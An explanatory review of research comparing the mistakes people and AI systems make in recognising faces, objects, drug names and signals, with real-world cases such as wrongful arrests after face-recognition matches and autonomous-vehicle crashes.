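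A face that is easy to match with another picture of the same person isn't necessarily easy to tell from a lookalike. In *Understanding face matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2022) made same-person and lookalike pairs from the same faces and found no reliable correlation between accuracy on the two (r = 0.16). Earlier work had found a strong correlation once people had become familiar with the faces. With strangers, people seem to judge how alike the two pictures look. The more similar the 71 students rated a same-person pair, the more often they got it right (r = 0.73 and 0.88 in two sets). The more similar they rated a lookalike pair, the less often they got it right (r = −0.79). The students rated the pairs after matching them, so their earlier answers may have influenced the ratings.

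Familiarity also helps when the image is poor. *More than a sum of parts* describes an experiment in which people compared portraits with low-quality security camera images. Those who knew the people pictured were correct about 90% of the time, and those who didn't were significantly less accurate with the same images.

### How often people fail to match strangers

In standard tests, people see two faces and answer "same" or "different", so guessing would be right half the time. The scores below for the original Glasgow test come from *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), those for its successor from *Face matching and metacognition*, and those for the Kent test from *Differences between and within individuals, and subprocesses of face cognition*.

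| Test | The two photographs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | Different cameras, a few minutes apart | 81.3% |
| Glasgow, newer version | Different expression, head angle and distance | 74.5% |
| Kent | A studio portrait and a student ID photograph | 68% |

On the Kent test, people were right about 74% of same-person pairs and 63% of different-person pairs. Errors are also common outside the laboratory. In a field study described in *Learning Faces*, supermarket staff missed more than half of the photo cards that showed someone other than the customer, even though they knew they were taking part in a study.

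Practice helps less than one might expect. White and Kemp's group tested staff at the passport office in Sydney by sending 34 students from desk to desk. Each student handed over a card with a code that brought up either their own photograph or one of a similar-looking student. Thirty officers had ten seconds to accept or reject each photograph. They accepted 14% of the false photographs and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. The real job is harder in some respects, because the genuine photographs in the test were only days old and the researchers had to pick each impostor from only 17 students of the same sex.

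When officers from the same office later compared new photographs with two-year-old ones or with current official ID, they mostly made the opposite error, judging two pictures of the same person to be of different people. Officers and a group of untrained students together correctly judged 70.9% of same-person pairs and 89.4% of different-person pairs. Ageing makes people look less like their old photographs without making them look more like anyone else, so whether viewers lean towards "same" or "different" depends partly on the pictures.

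The officers spent much longer than the students on these pairs, but were more accurate only when matching a new photograph with the same person's official ID. On the Glasgow test they averaged 79.2%, no better than the general public. They had been in the job for more than eight years on average, and those with more experience did no better. Some made no mistakes on a test, while others scored below 70%. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely find out whether a decision was right, which makes it hard to learn from mistakes. They suggest hiring people who are already good at the task.

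### Haste, and long hours of matching

Border staff also work under time pressure. Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) imitated this in *Matching Faces Against the Clock* with a picture of a queue and a dial that showed whether participants were keeping up with a target time. Participants could spend longer on a difficult pair and catch up later. With good photographs, groups given an average of 4 or 2 seconds per pair were about 85% correct, and a group given 1 second was about 75% correct.

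Psychologists use signal detection theory to tell whether hurried people distinguish faces less well or just say "same" more readily, which overall accuracy can't show. H is the share of same-person pairs that someone calls "same", and F is the share of different-person pairs that they call "same". The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

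c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means someone is better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The criterion, c, is below zero for a person who is biased towards answering "same" and above zero for one who is biased towards answering "different".

Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, used harder pairs, each with a studio portrait and an older photograph from a student ID. Only 15 of the 200 pairs showed different people, because impostors are rare at borders. Eighty students completed five blocks, in which the target time per pair either fell from 10 to 2 seconds or rose from 2 to 10. Varying the order let the researchers separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of time spent on the task.

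The table shows the change between the first and last blocks, averaged over both orders. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the group's average percentages.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 66% | 26% | 1.06 | +0.12 |
| Last block | 81% | 47% | 0.95 | −0.40 |

By the end, the students could tell faces apart about as well as before, but they were much more inclined to say "same". As a result, they accepted more genuine pairs and missed more impostors.

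Time pressure had a different effect. In the same experiment, d′ was lower with time targets of 4 and 2 seconds than with 10, while the criterion did not differ reliably between targets. But a second experiment, with 60 students, found a shift towards "same" when the target fell from 6 to 4 seconds. Time pressure mainly caused people to miss impostors, as accuracy on different-person pairs dropped to 54% at 4 and 2 seconds while accuracy on same-person pairs hardly changed.

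That pattern may not hold everywhere. In the 2016 experiments, where half the pairs showed different people, some students began with a 2-second target and ended with a 10-second one. Their accuracy on different-person pairs was 86% at both the start and the end, but their accuracy on same-person pairs rose from 81% to 95%. That gain probably came from both the extra time and a growing readiness to say "same". Across all these experiments, haste consistently makes people worse at telling faces apart, but only sometimes makes them more inclined to say "same". Long, repetitive work has that second effect much more reliably.

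Spending a long time on the task seems to cause more errors than haste does. In 2017, Fysh and Bindemann attributed an extra 5 to 7 percentage points of errors to haste, and up to 21 points on different-person pairs to time spent on the task. These estimates are rough, because each student saw only three or four different-person pairs per block. The longer time targets also put little pressure on students, who took about 3 seconds per pair even when they had 8.

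A Bayesian account like the one for misread words may partly explain the drift. The students knew that impostors were in the minority, so "same" was a good guess when the evidence was weak. Expectation can't be the whole cause, though, because Bindemann and colleagues found the same drift when half the pairs were impostors. Regular rest breaks don't prevent the drift, and psychologists still don't know why it happens.

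### Face recognition algorithms

A face recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates a score for how similar two lists are. If the score is above a threshold, the system outputs "same person". NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that the system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches and more false non-matches, so it works much like the criterion does for people.

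By 2018, algorithms had only just caught up with the people best at matching faces. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared five groups of people and four networks on the same difficult pairs of faces. The groups included forensic examiners, who compare faces for court cases; reviewers, who make quicker comparisons for police work; and super-recognisers, who have exceptional natural ability. The score, AUC, is the probability that an observer rates a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

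| People | Median AUC | Algorithm | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic examiners | 0.93 | Second 2017 network | 0.96 |
| Forensic reviewers | 0.87 | First 2017 network | 0.85 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 | 2016 network | 0.76 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | 2015 network | 0.68 |
| Students | 0.68 | | |

The professionals and super-recognisers had an advantage because they had three months to finish, while students had a single session. The test was also short, with twenty pairs according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), which ran later algorithms on the same images. Individual scores varied so much that each of the three specialist groups had at least one member who scored below the median student.

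Examiners and super-recognisers did not differ reliably in accuracy, but they used the rating scale differently. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole scale, while super-recognisers mostly gave very confident answers. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, a later comparison on another difficult test, reports averages of 97% for seven super-recognisers, 90% for examiners and 82% for students, though the gap between super-recognisers and examiners could have been due to chance.

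Algorithms have since improved greatly. When NIST tested searches of a large database of good portraits, the failure rate fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018. NIST now also tests one-to-one matching continuously. With the threshold set to allow about one false match per million comparisons between different people, the leading algorithms reject well under 1% of genuine pairs of good photographs. NIST charts one American developer's false non-match rate (the share of genuine pairs rejected) at that threshold from 2017 to 2026 and describes "broad durable gains". The leading group has become fairly stable. *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (2026), on the trade site Biometric Update, reported few changes at the top between the January and March rankings.

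The passport officers' 14% can't be compared directly with NIST's one false match in a million, because the officers faced impostors whom the researchers had chosen for their resemblance to the genuine cardholder. NIST's headline rate comes mostly from pairs of strangers who need not look alike. Even so, the best algorithms are now clearly more accurate than ordinary people at matching good photographs of strangers.

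Many systems still leave the final decision to a person. When a passport office searches for duplicate applications, software lists the most similar faces and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, untrained people got more than half of such lists wrong, and officers who checked about 60 a day did no better. The software had in effect searched the database for the lookalikes most likely to confuse them. Incorrect labels from a machine can also mislead people. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people were generally less accurate when a label gave the wrong answer than when it gave no answer. When a person and a system make the same error in these settings, the person may simply have followed the system.

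### Which faces defeat both

The 2018 comparison predates the use of error consistency, but it contains indirect evidence about whether examiners and networks make the same mistakes. Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of different observers. Combining one examiner with the best network gave a median AUC of 1.0, better than combining two examiners, but this could be simply because the network was more accurate than most examiners. The 2016 network provides better evidence. It scored only 0.76, far below a typical examiner, yet adding its ratings to an examiner's helped about as much as adding a second examiner's. A less accurate network can help that much only if it tends to make mistakes on different pairs than the examiner does. The test used only twenty pairs, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

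Both people and algorithms have trouble telling identical twins apart. In 2011, Soma Biswas and colleagues asked people whether two photographs showed the same person or identical twins. Participants were about 79% correct after viewing the photographs for 2 seconds and 93% correct with unlimited time, and they relied heavily on moles and scars. The algorithms of the time did worse. Current algorithms still generally accept identical twins as one person at ordinary thresholds. NIST (2022) devoted a report to the problem, using photographs from the Twins Days festival in Ohio and from immigration records.

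Poor images make both people and algorithms more likely to miss that two photographs show the same person. In studies that Fysh and Bindemann cite, degrading one photograph in a pair reduced people's accuracy on same-person pairs far more than on different-person pairs. Algorithms likewise produce more false non-matches when a picture comes from a webcam or an airport kiosk rather than a proper portrait session. An obvious shared cause is that blur and bad angles remove the details that would show the likeness.

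Other changes mislead only people or only machines. People miss more impostors when a photograph sits inside a passport-style frame, but an algorithm that first crops the image to the face should be unaffected. Glasses can have the opposite effect. The psychologist Rob Jenkins told Canadian parliamentarians, in remarks published by openparliament.ca (2022), that adding a pair would not change whom a person sees but can cause errors in some computer systems. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had exploited this weakness in 2016 with printed spectacle frames whose pattern made a network identify a male researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich, although a human observer would have seen a man in garish glasses.

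### Whether limited experience explains the errors

People are worse at recognising faces from ethnic groups that they have seen less often. Christian Meissner and John Brigham combined the results of 39 articles in 2001 and found that people were 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face correctly if it came from their own group. They were 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen before if it came from another group.

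Algorithms show a similar pattern. In 2019 NIST reported that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. With good photographs, most algorithms produced the most false matches for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and the fewest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces. NIST still publishes false match and false non-match rates by age, sex and race in *FRTE Demographics*.

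The obvious explanation is that people and networks both learn from a limited range of faces. A 2005 study by Sandy Sangrigoli and colleagues supports this for people. It tested adults who had been born in Korea and adopted by French families between the ages of three and nine. The adoptees recognised White faces better than Asian ones, as French people do.

Researchers can test the explanation directly in networks by changing the training images, as Katharina Dobs, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues did in 2023. A convolutional network trained to identify mostly White faces was worse with Asian faces, and one trained on Asian faces was worse with White faces. Networks trained to recognise objects did not show the human pattern. Because the errors changed with the training images, this is stronger evidence than similar scores would be that people and networks make these errors for the same reason.

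But training a network on more balanced data doesn't always make its accuracy more even across groups. In 2021 Matthew Gwilliam and colleagues found that training a network only on African faces produced smaller differences between groups than training it on equal numbers from each group. A year earlier, Vítor Albiero and colleagues had trained networks on seven mixtures of men and women and found that the gap in accuracy between the sexes was smallest when the training set contained more men than women. Experience explains part of the difference between groups, but some groups' photographs may also be harder to match for other reasons, such as lighting, hairstyle or make-up.

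### Faces in objects

People also see faces where there are none, as in a plug socket or the front of a car, which psychologists call face pareidolia. In 2009 Nouchine Hadjikhani and colleagues recorded a response to face-like objects in a face-selective area of the brain after only about 165 ms. In 2020 Susan Wardle and colleagues found that the brain's activity for such objects at first resembled its activity for human faces, but within about 250 ms had become more like its activity for ordinary objects. People still see the illusory face after that, but they don't mistake the socket for a person. In search tasks, people find an object with an illusory face faster than a similar object without one, though not as fast as a real face.

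A face detector is a network that locates faces in an image without identifying them. In *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), Mark Hamilton and colleagues tested a leading detector on about 5,000 photographs in which people had marked illusory faces. The detector found far fewer of these faces than people had, but it found more after further training on animal faces. People may therefore see faces in objects partly because they learned, or evolved, to notice animals as well as other people. However, the experiment shows only that such training can make a network behave more like a person. It can't show that human pareidolia arose this way, and training on any broader range of faces might have a similar effect.

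Hamilton's group also predicted that illusory faces would be most common in images of medium complexity. A very plain image has nothing to serve as eyes and a mouth, and a very busy one has other details that spoil the arrangement. Tests on people supported this prediction.

A network that detects a face in an electrical socket may be responding to the arrangement of the holes or to something else, such as the rounded outline. To distinguish these cases, *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) compares each face-like region with three control regions from the same photograph that lack the arrangement. The test also accounts for the kind of face people see, since they read some objects as human and others as animals, cartoon characters or aliens. A model that labels an alien-looking socket "human" has detected a face but has not made the same mistake as people.

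## Recorded mistakes by people and by systems in use

People in experiments know they are being tested, and they usually meet more lookalikes in an hour than they would in an ordinary month. Diaries, hospital reports, court papers and accident investigations show which mistakes happen outside experiments and what the consequences are. These records are much less useful for estimating how often mistakes happen, because hardly anyone records correct recognitions.

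### Mistaking people in everyday life

In a 1985 study by Young, Hay and Ellis, 22 people, most of them students, noted every difficulty they had in recognising someone. After a week's practice, they did this for seven weeks and produced 922 reports. The counts below come from Psychology Explains the World's *A Diary Study of Face Recognition*, which gives only a total of 314 for cases of mistaken identity. *A descriptive study on misidentifications of a person as a familiar person* (Itoh, Miura and Shimane, 2023) divides that total into 272 and 42.

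| What happened | Reports |
|---|---|
| Took a stranger for someone they knew | 272 |
| Took one person they knew for another | 42 |
| Found someone familiar but could recall nothing else | 233 |
| Could not recall everything about someone, such as the name | 190 |
| Failed to recognise someone they knew | 114 |
| Could not decide whether it was a particular person | 35 |
| Gave someone the wrong name | 9 |
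| Took someone they knew for a mere lookalike | 4 |
| Other | 23 |

Many of these mistakes are lapses of memory rather than of sight. When diarists took a stranger for someone they knew, they had a poor view in 55% of cases and corrected themselves within ten seconds in 69%. When they failed to recognise someone they knew, they had a good view in 82% of cases. Brédart and Young report in *Self-recognition in everyday life* that the person was highly familiar to the diarist in 42% of these failures. Andrews (2015) attributes about 16% of them to context, such as meeting someone in an unexpected place.

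This seems to contradict the face-matching experiments, in which poor images mainly made people miss that two photographs showed the same person. But diarists could only report mistakes they noticed. Someone who takes a stranger for a friend discovers the mistake on coming closer, while someone who walks past a friend on a dark street may never find out unless the friend says hello.

The number of reports also depends on what researchers ask for. Itoh and colleagues asked 121 people in Japan how often they had mistaken one person for another in the past year, and the average answer was about six times. The same people then kept a diary for two weeks and recorded mistakes at a rate of 19 a year, or about 12 among those who said they had paid no more attention to others than usual. The 1985 diarists reported the equivalent of 106 a year each. They had to record every kind of difficulty, which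 may have made them look harder at strangers.

Itoh's participants also rated how alike the two people were, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very). In the diaries, faces averaged only 1.54, compared with 2.40 for hairstyle and 2.25 for build. Experiments with cropped photographs of faces leave out most of what misled these people. The faces were less alike when participants had some expectation of seeing the person, averaging 1.29, compared with 1.96 when they had not expected to see the person at all. Similarly, Slattery's readers apparently took "brunch" for "branch" mainly when the sentence had prepared them for either word.

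In 18% of the diary cases, the participant was looking for the person they thought they saw. Most people probably spend far less than 18% of their time looking for someone in particular, so searching may greatly raise the risk of such a mistake. Nobody recorded how long participants spent searching, so the diaries aren't enough to test this.

Close resemblance can lead people to misidentify even their own face. Brédart and Young collected 51 incidents in which students had trouble recognising their own face. Five students had mistaken it for someone else's, in each case a sister's or a cousin's.

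### Medicines with similar names

Pharmacists and nurses sometimes confuse hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, with hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. *"Look-alike" and "sound-alike" medicines* (Cassius, Davis and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that similar names cause a quarter of the errors in which a patient receives the wrong drug. The estimate doesn't separate misheard names from misread ones.

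Individual reports can be just as hard to interpret. By June 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received 50 reports of mix-ups between Brintellix, an antidepressant, and Brilinta, which prevents blood clots. The manufacturer renamed Brintellix the following year. The names look and sound similar, but they also begin with the same three letters, so they can appear close together in a prescribing menu. A doctor could have read both names correctly and then clicked on the wrong line.

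Many hospitals try to prevent misreading with "Tall Man" lettering, which capitalizes the parts that differ between two similar drug names, as in hydrALAZINE and hydrOXYzine. Heck, Groh and colleagues drew up a list of names to print this way after three mix-ups at their hospital in Hannover (*Proposal of a Tall Man Letter list for German-speaking countries*, 2021). Laboratory results are fairly encouraging. In a 2004 study by Ruth Filik and colleagues, people searching for a drug among packs with similar names picked the wrong pack less often when the names had Tall Man letters.

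There is less evidence from hospitals. *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* (Larmené-Beld, Alting and Taxis, 2018) covers 16 studies of ways to prevent these errors, 11 of which tested Tall Man lettering. Only three of the 16 took place in a healthcare setting. In 2016 Wenjun Zhong and colleagues examined nine years of prescriptions at 42 American children's hospitals and found no detectable fall in likely mix-ups after the lettering came into wide use. The benefit may be real but too small to detect among such rare errors, and the lettering doesn't help a doctor who misheard a name or remembered the wrong one.

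Experiments can isolate the visual part of drug-name errors. When Bruce Lambert and colleagues showed pharmacists blurred drug names in 2003, the pharmacists identified frequently prescribed names more accurately than rare ones, as a Bayesian account of reading predicts. Error reports can't easily test this prediction, since a common drug may appear in many reports simply because pharmacists handle it often. The FDA receives more than 100,000 reports of suspected medication errors a year, according to *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors*, but published accounts of wrong-drug errors are often anecdotal.

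### Signals and runways

On 5 October 1999 a train passed a red signal near London's Paddington station and hit an express, killing 31 people. The driver who passed the signal died in the crash, so investigators could not question him. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that he had probably misread the signal as allowing him to go on, because it was badly placed and low sun was shining on it.

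Other drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. Investigators know this because British railways record such errors even when no harm results. Repeated mistakes by different drivers suggest that the signal was hard to read, which nobody could have inferred from a single crash.

Expectation contributed to a near-disaster at San Francisco airport in July 2017. An Air Canada crew, landing at night, lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and descended to about 60 feet above the ground before climbing away. The airport had closed one of two parallel runways and turned off its lights. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the pilots expected to see two lit runways, so they mistook the open runway for the closed one and the taxiway for the open one. Their briefing papers had mentioned the closure. There is no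 recording of what the pilots said during the approach, because the cockpit recorder had recorded over it before investigators asked for it.

### Cars that misread signs and objects

Since July 2024 the European Union has required every new car to have a system that tells the driver when they are speeding. Most of these systems combine a camera that reads signs with a digital map. Under the EU's rules, a car must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a test drive. Unlike most accident records, this measure counts successes as well as failures. But it isn't the share of signs that the camera reads correctly, because the map can supply the correct limit when the camera misreads a sign, and one missed sign can leave the display wrong for miles.

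Some of the errors that drivers complain about happen when the camera reads a number correctly but the system applies it to the wrong road or vehicle. A car may pick up the limit for an exit lane, or the sticker on the back of a lorry that shows the lorry's own maximum speed. CLIP made a similar error when it read "iPod" correctly and applied it to an apple. A person might make the same mistake with an exit sign, but hardly ever with a sticker on a lorry.

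Self-driving cars keep detailed logs, which makes some of their errors easier to reconstruct than a person's. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which a person would normally remember, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, who might have braked, was looking at a phone.

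A person and a machine can miss the same object for unrelated reasons. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB concluded that the system was not designed to recognise a lorry crossing its path, and that the driver was relying on it and paying too little attention to the road. Tesla had said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, which suggests instead that both missed it because of low contrast.

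In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in glare, fog or dust while the company's "Full Self-Driving" software was in use. One killed a pedestrian. A year later NHTSA opened another investigation, after 58 reports of Teslas breaking traffic laws, some by running red lights. We can't tell from these numbers whether the software sees worse than a person without also knowing how often it handled glare and red lights correctly, and how human drivers coped with the same ones.

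### Witnesses and lineups

A witness to a crime often gets one short look at a stranger, under stress, and has to recognise the face weeks later. Scientific American quotes a finding by the Innocence Project, an American charity, that mistaken witnesses played a part in 69% of the wrongful convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. This figure does not measure how often witnesses are wrong, because DNA can clear people only where the culprit left some behind. Many of those cases are rapes, in which the victim often saw the attacker and testified.

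Police lineups give a better idea of the error rate because they include fillers, people the police know are innocent. Gary Wells and colleagues pooled studies of more than 6,000 real lineups in 2020 and found that witnesses had picked a filler about 24% of the time. Witnesses had picked the suspect about 41% of the time, and nobody knows how many of those choices were also wrong.

Colloff, Wade and Strange tested 8,925 people with lineups in which the suspect had a distinctive feature. When the fillers lacked the feature, people picked the suspect more often and were worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

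### Arrests after a wrong face match

Police increasingly find suspects by running a crime-scene picture through face recognition software. In most departments a person must then confirm the match. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) lists 15 publicly known American cases in which police arrested the wrong person after such a search.

Police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, in August 2024 after a face recognition match, and prosecutors later dropped the case. According to the complaint, which gives only his side, an officer was looking for a man who had tried to lure a child out of a restaurant more than 300 miles away. The officer had the security footage, but the pictures he sent to other police agencies were probably phone photographs of a screen playing it. The man's face was turned and partly in shadow. A sergeant ran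 the pictures through the software and reported a "93% match". The officer compared the footage with an old mugshot and told Dillon by phone that he was convinced it was him. Dillon replied that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager then picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was 100% sure.

The table compares this case with three others. The details come from the complaint, Garvie (2023), the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* and Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

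| Person arrested | Who agreed with the software | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, 2019 | A detective | The suspect's photograph and Parks's mugshot |
| Robert Williams, 2020 | A security contractor who was not at the scene | The footage that the software had searched and a photo lineup |
| Robert Dillon, 2024 | An officer and a restaurant manager | The footage and a mugshot; a two-month-old memory and a photo lineup |
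| Angela Lipps, 2025 | A detective | Security video, a driving licence and social media pictures |

In the Lipps case, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw money. Officers in a neighbouring city had run a facial recognition search on the photograph from a fake ID, and Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that the search had also covered the security footage, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). A fake ID need not show the person carrying it, so the software could have matched the photograph correctly even though the police identified the wrong woman as the thief. The detective cited facial features, body type and hairstyle as reasons for identifying Lipps, PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports. Hair and build were also the features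 that most often misled Itoh's participants. Lipps, who lived in Tennessee and said she had never been to Fargo, spent more than five months in custody. She sued in September 2026, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (2026).

Courts have begun to rule on arrests that follow face recognition matches. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit proceed against a detective who had allegedly relied on a face match alone. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

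### Whether the two errors were independent

A witness's identification and a software match to the same man are strong evidence together only if they are independent, and in these cases they were not. Williams's "witness" had seen only the footage that the software had already searched, so a misleading image could cause the same error in both.

Dillon's manager had her own memory of the suspect, but the software had put Dillon in the lineup because he resembled the man in the footage. The police chose fillers who looked like Dillon rather than the culprit. Even if he was innocent, Dillon would probably look more like the man she remembered than the other five did. His lawyers argue that her choice merely repeated the software's error, and this seems right.

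An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a search leaves a 20% chance that the suspect is guilty, or odds of 1 to 4. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time, and an innocent one 5% of the time if he was found through an unrelated clue. A pick then multiplies the odds by 60/5, or 12, and raises the chance of guilt to 75%. But if the software chose the innocent suspect because he resembles the culprit, witnesses might pick him 40% of the time. A pick would then multiply the odds by only 60/40, or 1.5, and raise the chance of guilt to 27%.

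Large databases make such lookalikes almost inevitable. The Florida system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so even at one false match per million comparisons, a single search would return about 38 wrong images. If the culprit isn't in the database, every result is wrong. In a sense, the software may not have made a mistake, since its task was to find similar faces and it found one. The 93% was a measure of similarity, not the probability that Dillon was the culprit.

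Knowing the software's answer can also change how similar two faces look to people. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 149 people compared a suspect with three lookalikes, to which the researchers had randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each face's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7. The face marked 98 averaged 4.21, and the face marked 84 averaged 3.20. About 74% of participants identified one of the three as the culprit, although all three were presumably innocent. In a second task, people most often picked whichever man had supposedly committed similar crimes before.

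People seem to rely on software more when the picture is poor, as crime-scene pictures usually are. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports that masks made people less accurate and more influenced by the algorithm, but no less confident. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that people who saw the system's verdict without its similarity score tended to answer "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs.

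We can't tell from these arrests whether the officers would have made the same mistakes unaided. To find out, someone would have to show them the crime-scene picture and a mixed set of faces, without saying which one the software had chosen. Without such a test, the arrests are poor evidence that people and networks confuse the same faces.

### What never reaches the records

We can't calculate an error rate from the 15 known arrests. The Florida system alone runs more than 8,000 searches a month, and nobody has published how many lead to an arrest or how many of those arrests are correct. According to beSpacific's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests*, the Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations that used face recognition and found that police seldom told defendants about it, which leaves those defendants unable to challenge the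 search.

Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* notes that 17 police departments gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the 23 that kept detailed records, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence. One police report called an unconfirmed result a "100% match", according to the Post's article in the AI Incident Database.

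Cases can also take years to surface. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but the public learned of it only in April 2026. A growing list may therefore reflect better reporting as much as more mistakes. The lists also contain errors. One entry in the AI Incident Database dates Robert Williams's arrest to 2022, but it happened in 2020.

The records are fairly consistent with the experiments on lookalikes and expectation, but they contain little evidence about haste because diarists, pharmacists and witnesses rarely know how long they looked. The quick corrections in the 1985 diaries suggest that a second look often helps. But it may not, as in Dillon's case, where more than seven months passed between the search and the request for a warrant.

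Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, then gave them the verdict of a system that was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done better by accepting every verdict. They changed their answers more often after 2 seconds (17.7% of pairs) than after 10 (14.8%). When the system was wrong, its advice lowered their accuracy at every viewing time, and the drop was not reliably larger when they had less time. However, the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, too few to rule out that time pressure made the drop larger.

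## People and networks tested on the same images

In laboratory studies, researchers show people and networks the same images and give both the same list of possible answers. The people choose their answers without knowing the network's, unlike the police officers who checked face recognition matches.

Much of this work comes from researchers in Tübingen, Germany, and follows one procedure. A person sees an image for 200 ms, usually followed by a mask, and picks one of 16 broad categories. The networks classify the same image files. Nearly everyone names clear photographs correctly, so the researchers mostly use distorted images, which produce enough errors to compare.

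### Early networks erred like one another

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three convolutional networks on twelve kinds of distorted image. People did better on nearly all of them. Training a network on one kind of distortion could raise its accuracy above people's, but only for that kind. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise still did badly on images with uniform noise.

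Two years later, in the paper that introduced error consistency, Geirhos and colleagues asked whether people and networks misclassify the same images. They tested 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The images included line drawings, black silhouettes, and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The table shows κ for the cue-conflict images, of which each observer judged 1,280.

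| Pair of observers | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.08 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.07 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.71 |

CORnet-S is a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system. It did very well on Brain-Score, which ranks networks by how closely they match brain recordings and primate behaviour. But it missed largely the same images as the feedforward ResNet-50 and agreed with people no more than the much older AlexNet did, so adding recurrence was evidently not enough to produce humanlike errors.

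More accurate networks agreed with people more on silhouettes, where people named 75% correctly and the networks 54%, but not on the cue-conflict images or the line drawings. On ordinary photographs, more accurate networks agreed with people less, but there were few errors to compare because people and networks were both about 96% correct and only two people took part.

A larger study in 2021 compared 52 networks with people on 17 sets of images, using about 85,000 human answers. By then, the best networks were more accurate than people on most of the distorted images. But people still agreed with one another more than with any network about which images were hard. CLIP agreed with people more than the other networks did, and in many cases κ rose when a network had learned from a much larger collection of images.

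### Distortions that networks have not seen before

Noise and blur are no longer a good test of how networks handle unfamiliar images, because the huge internet collections now used to train them already contain noisy and blurred pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore devised six distortions that hardly ever occur online and tested 58 networks and 19 people on them. The people saw each image for a fairly long time, 2.5 seconds, and then had 2 seconds to choose an answer.

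The table gives the accuracy of the best person and the best network on each distortion, averaged over five strengths.

| Distortion | Best person | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: other pictures of similar colour replace each tile | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched: blocks shift sideways and the colours separate | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines: short, bent lines replace the picture | 55.3% | 58.2% |
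| Luminance checkerboard: alternate squares become lighter and darker | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes: stars, circles and squares cover the picture | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers: small pieces of other pictures cover it | 35.7% | 53.4% |

Across all six distortions, the best single network averaged 67.5%, the best people 55.2%, and all participants together 47.0%. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the images. People did better only in some conditions, such as the strongest version of the vertical lines, where they beat every network.

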